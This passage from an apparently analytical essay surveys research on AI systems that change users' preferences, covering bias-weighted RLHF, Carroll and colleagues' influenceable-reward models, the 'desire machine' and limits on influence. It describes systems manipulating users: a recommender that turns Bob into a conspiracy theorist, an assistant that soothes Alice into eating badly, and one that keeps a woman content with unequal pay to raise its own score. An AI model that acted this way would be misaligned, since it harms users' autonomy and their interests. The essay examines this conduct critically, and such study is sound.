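Suppose the woman hears the facts and says that her rate is still fine. An assistant might conclude that she has adapted even more deeply than it thought. On the figures in the example, that would be bad reasoning. If one mistaken person in five revises and nobody with a sound preference does, then 80 per cent of mistaken people stand by their preference, and so does everyone else. The chance that she is mistaken, given that she stands by hers, is:

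(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

Her answer should therefore lower the assistant's estimate that she is mistaken to slightly below 0.3. Her answer could be a sign of error only if people with sound preferences gave way more often than people with mistaken ones, which would suggest a fault in how the assistant informs people. If the assistant instead raised its estimate each time she disagreed, the estimate could pass 0.44, and the assistant would override her because she kept saying no.

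Developers can make a similar mistake during training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to estimate the chance, D, that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias. They then gave each choice its own value of β, so that suspect choices had less influence on training:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 10 per cent chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02.

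The method worked well on questions designed to provoke biased answers. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these ratings with a fixed β gave the right answer only 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for one trained with the adjusted values. The gains were large for biases the judging model recognised reliably and close to zero for those it could not recognise.

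But all of these questions had a designated right answer. One well-known error is to think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For some biases, the judging model tended to misidentify which answer was the biased one, and Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since they needed outside information to tell a correct account of people's errors from its reverse. In the wage case, a developer would need labelled examples of women who are wrong to be content with their pay, and people would disagree about the labels.

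Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. They reply that they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence of correcting mistakes about probability, but it would not justify a developer adding "is content with low pay" or "refuses to move" to the list of biases.

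The check devised by Milli and colleagues suggests a better response to frequent disagreement. If an assistant's model implies that most people who refuse distant jobs are making a mistake, the developer should first look for something missing from the model, such as a sick parent or a wife who likes her own job.

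## Can a system serve preferences without changing them?

Deferring to a preference is neutral only if acting on the preference leaves it unchanged. An assistant can change a preference without ever treating it as mistaken. If the man in the relocation case loses interest in moving because his filter shows him only local jobs, his assistant is then serving a preference it helped produce.

Most AI alignment methods give each person one fixed reward function, and so assume that a system can serve preferences without changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change that state.

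In this model, a system influences someone if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Telling the man about the forty hidden jobs therefore counts as influence if it changes how he rates them. The definition covers both good and bad influence without distinguishing them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then does nothing for one step, he returns to his original preferences. These are his scores for each step:

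| Bob's preferences | System shows theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Altered | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as it occurs, so that each step counts by the preferences he has when the system acts. Over H steps, the totals are:

- Showing him theories every time: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200
- Doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, the total is 0 if the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and 20 if it leaves him alone, so it leaves him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over twelve they are 1,000 and 120. The system will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist over any horizon longer than two steps, although nobody told it to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks over time have much the same goal, since each click reflects what the user is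 like at that moment.

A critic could reply that −100 is too high a score if Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist. Over twelve steps, rating the first step below −980 would protect him. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores to keep getting the theories, and each Bob could continue adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, as does Pettigrew's weighting of past and future selves.

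Making the system plan only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob but not everyone. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets more clicks at first, even though it later makes users trust the recommendations less. Planning further ahead can let a system learn to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored it.

### Loyalty to the original preferences

A developer could instead have the system judge everything by the preferences a person had at the start. Each step scores 10 under Bob's original preferences if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him theories, so the system would leave him alone.

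But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he recovers, it will show him more and draw him back in, because it still scores its choices by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, since he will probably say he still wants the theories if he is still seeing them.

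In the wage case, suppose the assistant learns the woman's preferences in the week she says her rate is fine. She gives high scores to letters about longer hours and low scores to remarks about pay. A year later, a colleague wins the men's rate and she begins to wonder about her own. The assistant still relies on last year's preferences, so it keeps leaving out remarks about pay. It would preserve her adaptation even though nobody had decided her rate was fair.

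Counting her satisfaction as it occurs might not help her either. Suppose a contented month is worth 5 to her, a month of wanting the men's rate without getting it is worth 2, and a month at the men's rate is worth 8. If raising the subject gives her a chance p of getting the rate, and otherwise leaves her wanting it, the expected value of each later month is:

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

This exceeds 5 only if p is above one half. With a 40 per cent chance of a rise, the assistant would score higher on its own measure by keeping her satisfied.

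Serving a person's original preferences also doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original preferences encourages him until he becomes one. He is miserable, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

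### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment, for that moment | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the sake of his later satisfaction |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole period | Influences Bob even over a single step, because his altered 100 beats his original 10 |
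| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for the whole period | Locks preferences in, or pushes Derek into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Cannot aim at better preferences than those, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
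| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Optimising for final reward can lead an assistant to change what the user wants, though this objective may seem the most reasonable because people often judge best in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her final satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start. Standard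 RLHF resembles final-reward optimisation because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

The view that a helper should serve informed preferences is a version of privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition the same way. They see nothing wrong with such a rule if the developer picks the right preferences, but deciding which preferences are right is the original problem.

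Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a system to be unambiguously desirable (UD), which means it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the systems that pass, the developer must choose one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without becoming worse under another.

### Does every notion fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The first part of that conclusion is well supported, because one clear example, even an invented one, is enough to show that a notion can permit such influence.

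The evidence of excessive caution is weaker. Carroll and colleagues marked how acceptably each rule behaved in five examples, and neither constrained real-time reward nor ParetoUD got a clearly bad mark in any of them. Doing nothing is the right way to treat Bob. The drawback of caution is clearer in teaching and therapy, which they mention as cases where influence may be the purpose. A tutor forbidden to change what a pupil cares about could hardly get the pupil interested in chemistry.

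ParetoUD can also be too permissive, because it applies to everything a system does taken together. Suppose the system that shows Bob conspiracy theories also does his paperwork, which is worth 200 per step to him whatever he believes.

| System | Original Bob | Altered Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Paperwork only | 210 | 100 |
| Paperwork and theories | 100 | 300 |

Both Bobs prefer the full package to having no system, and they don't both prefer paperwork alone to the package, so ParetoUD allows the package. It could therefore allow a good deal of manipulation by an assistant whose services are useful enough to outweigh it. The overall conclusion still holds, but ParetoUD belongs in both of its categories.

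A ninth rule might still succeed where these eight fail, so Carroll and colleagues also give a more general argument, based on a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she wants no nudges. Once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet someone might think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If both judgements are correct, no rule that relies only on the scores and on how preferences change can get both cases right.

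This argument covers rules that nobody has thought of yet, but it works only because the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Perhaps the theories gave Bob false beliefs, whereas exercise taught Diana something true about how she feels afterwards. Or perhaps Diana asked for the nudges when she signed up. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, and doubt that a developer could ever put everything relevant into it. It follows that a developer needs more than scores, but not that the problem has no acceptable solution. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

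### The desire machine

A system that aims to satisfy preferences can succeed by changing the world or by changing what the person wants. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, describes a hypothetical machine that takes the second method to its limit by altering people's brains so that they want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, but they also lose any reason to act and sink into lethargy.

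The paper presents the desire machine as a counterpart to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experience they like while nothing they want really happens. A theory that values only pleasure seems to imply that people should enter the experience machine, but a desire theory need not, because their desires remain unfulfilled. The desire machine fulfills all their desires, so a simple desire theory such as Heathwood's seems to imply that people should enter it.

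If a defender of desire theories judges the change by the desires people have beforehand, almost any change looks like a mistake, because people who lose a desire stop working to fulfil it. By that standard, we should all have kept the ambitions we had at five. Judging the change by the desires people have afterwards favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, so wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting what one already has would be best. The same problems arise when an AI system is evaluated by initial or final reward.

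Another reply is that desires should change only in ways that make them more coherent. The machine breaks this rule by replacing them wholesale. *The Desire Machine* objects that growing up breaks it too, and that a tyrant's desires may be perfectly coherent. The reply also explains only why people shouldn't enter the machine. It still implies that they would be better off if they did.

The paper's own answer is that desires can be more or less fitting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A satisfied desire adds to well-being in proportion to how fitting it is. In an example with invented numbers, someone with six satisfied desires, each with a fit of 0.9, scores 5.4. After the machine, the same person has ten satisfied desires with an average fit of 0.4, and scores 4. What is fitting can vary between individuals. For example, dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not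 for its owner.

This would explain what is wrong with making the woman in the wage case content with unequal pay. But, like Superson's condition about equal worth, it relies on a standard that does not come from her own desires.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, discusses a pill imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson that would erase a man's love for his spouse and his work and give him different desires that are easier to fulfil. The post favours "preference-affecting" views, on which it is valuable to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. On such a view, the altered Bob's hundreds of points could not make up for the original Bob's −100.

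That protects Bob, but it would also protect the woman's adaptation. If she doesn't yet want the men's rate, a helper couldn't count the satisfaction she would get from wanting and receiving it as a reason to awaken the desire.

### Asking people how they want to change

Franklin and colleagues propose asking people in advance how they want their preferences to change. They also count wishes about which preferences to have, such as a man's wish that he had no racist instincts.

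Existing guidance on influence provides some starting points. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Thaler condemns "sludge", which includes making it needlessly slow or complicated for people to do what is good for them. Designers can audit a product for sludge.

To apply the proposal, a developer would have to ask users beforehand which changes to their preferences, and which methods of changing them, they accept, and how strongly they feel about each. Strength matters because Franklin and colleagues do not think a weak wish about one's preferences should automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The developer would also have to find out which features change what people want, for example by withholding a feature from a random group of users.

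This could supply the information missing from the cases of Bob and Diana, because Bob might refuse in advance and Diana might agree. But Diana may answer differently when she is tired. The woman in the wage case may say she never wants to become someone who resents her employer, and this wish could be as adapted as her contentment.

### Setting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that any system people use for long will shape their preferences. They propose that such a system should improve people's well-being within five limits.

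| Constraint | What the system must avoid | What the developer must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Setting a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against each other | How often these recommend different choices |
| Reflective endorsement | Leading the person along a course they later reject | How much they would, at the end, prefer a course they could have taken |
| Bounded influence | Shifting preferences too far or too fast | How far preferences differ from those under a chosen baseline |
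| Epistemic integrity | Making the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate | The error in those beliefs before and after |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options while it is unsure what the person wants | How sure the system is, and how much control the person keeps over what happens next |

The desire machine is a useful test of these limits. Its users endorse everything afterwards, their wants and values no longer conflict, and they don't have to believe anything false. The constraint on empowerment might exclude it, since people who never want anything to be different have little use for their options. Bounded influence excludes it most clearly, so ruling out the machine depends heavily on how well that constraint works.

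Kanwal and Tran measure the difference from the baseline at each moment, Δ(t), and set a limit, B, on the total:

*Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(T) ≤ B*

The total counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose an honest conversation in January makes the man one point more willing to move, on a scale of ten, and the effect lasts all year. Measured monthly, it adds 12 to the total. A trick that makes him three points more willing but wears off within a month adds only 3. A limit of 10 would therefore allow the trick and rule out the conversation. Kanwal and Tran also cap the difference at any one moment, which could rule out the trick, but the conversation would still exceed the limit on the total.

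The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, the woman would have stayed content with her rate, so anything that leads her to want more uses up the allowance. Kanwal and Tran concede that this kind of baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be needed.

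They suggest comparing a system for education with a human tutor. A developer could similarly compare an assistant with a solicitor who tells every client in the woman's position that she may have a claim. If hearing this would have led her to want the men's rate, an assistant that said nothing would have moved her preferences away from this baseline. Whether silence is neutral therefore depends on what the developer thinks she should have been able to expect.

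### Lock-in across a society

The same problem can affect whole populations. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had built AI, aligned it with the values of their time, and seen it spread as widely as language models have now. Its values would look repressive today, and people's reliance on it might have slowed the moral changes that came later. Developers could prevent this by retraining their systems whenever values change, but retraining is so expensive that they may put it off.

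In Freedman's cheaper method, a program learns a few basic reward functions from a large set of judgements by many people. A short list of weights on these functions then describes each person. A "jury" of these individual models votes on the system's possible answers. Later, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions, works out their weights, and adds them to the jury. Earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough to work out one person's weights. Freedman tested the method on simulated people with the values of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

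A developer would therefore need to collect new judgements regularly from people who represent everyone the system affects. This would keep the system up to date, but it would not show why values had changed. If a million women had become more content with low pay because their assistants never mentioned it, the new jurors would report that contentment and the system would adopt it. The basic reward functions also stay the same, so a concern missing from the original judgements may be hard to express later with any set of weights.

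To catch that kind of change, a developer would have to study what people can imagine as well as what they prefer. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, describe how stories, images and advice affect which possibilities seem open to a person. They think AI deserves particular scrutiny because it gives personalised advice in private, where others cannot criticise it as they could an advertisement, and because a few companies control most of it. They also warn that examining a system's answers is not enough, because the same answer can affect two readers differently.

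In the wage case, a developer could ask women what they might request from their employers, give the assistant to a random half of them, and ask them all again three months later. If the women who had used it now mentioned a pay rise less often than the others did, the assistant would have narrowed what they thought possible, even if it had written every letter exactly as its user asked.
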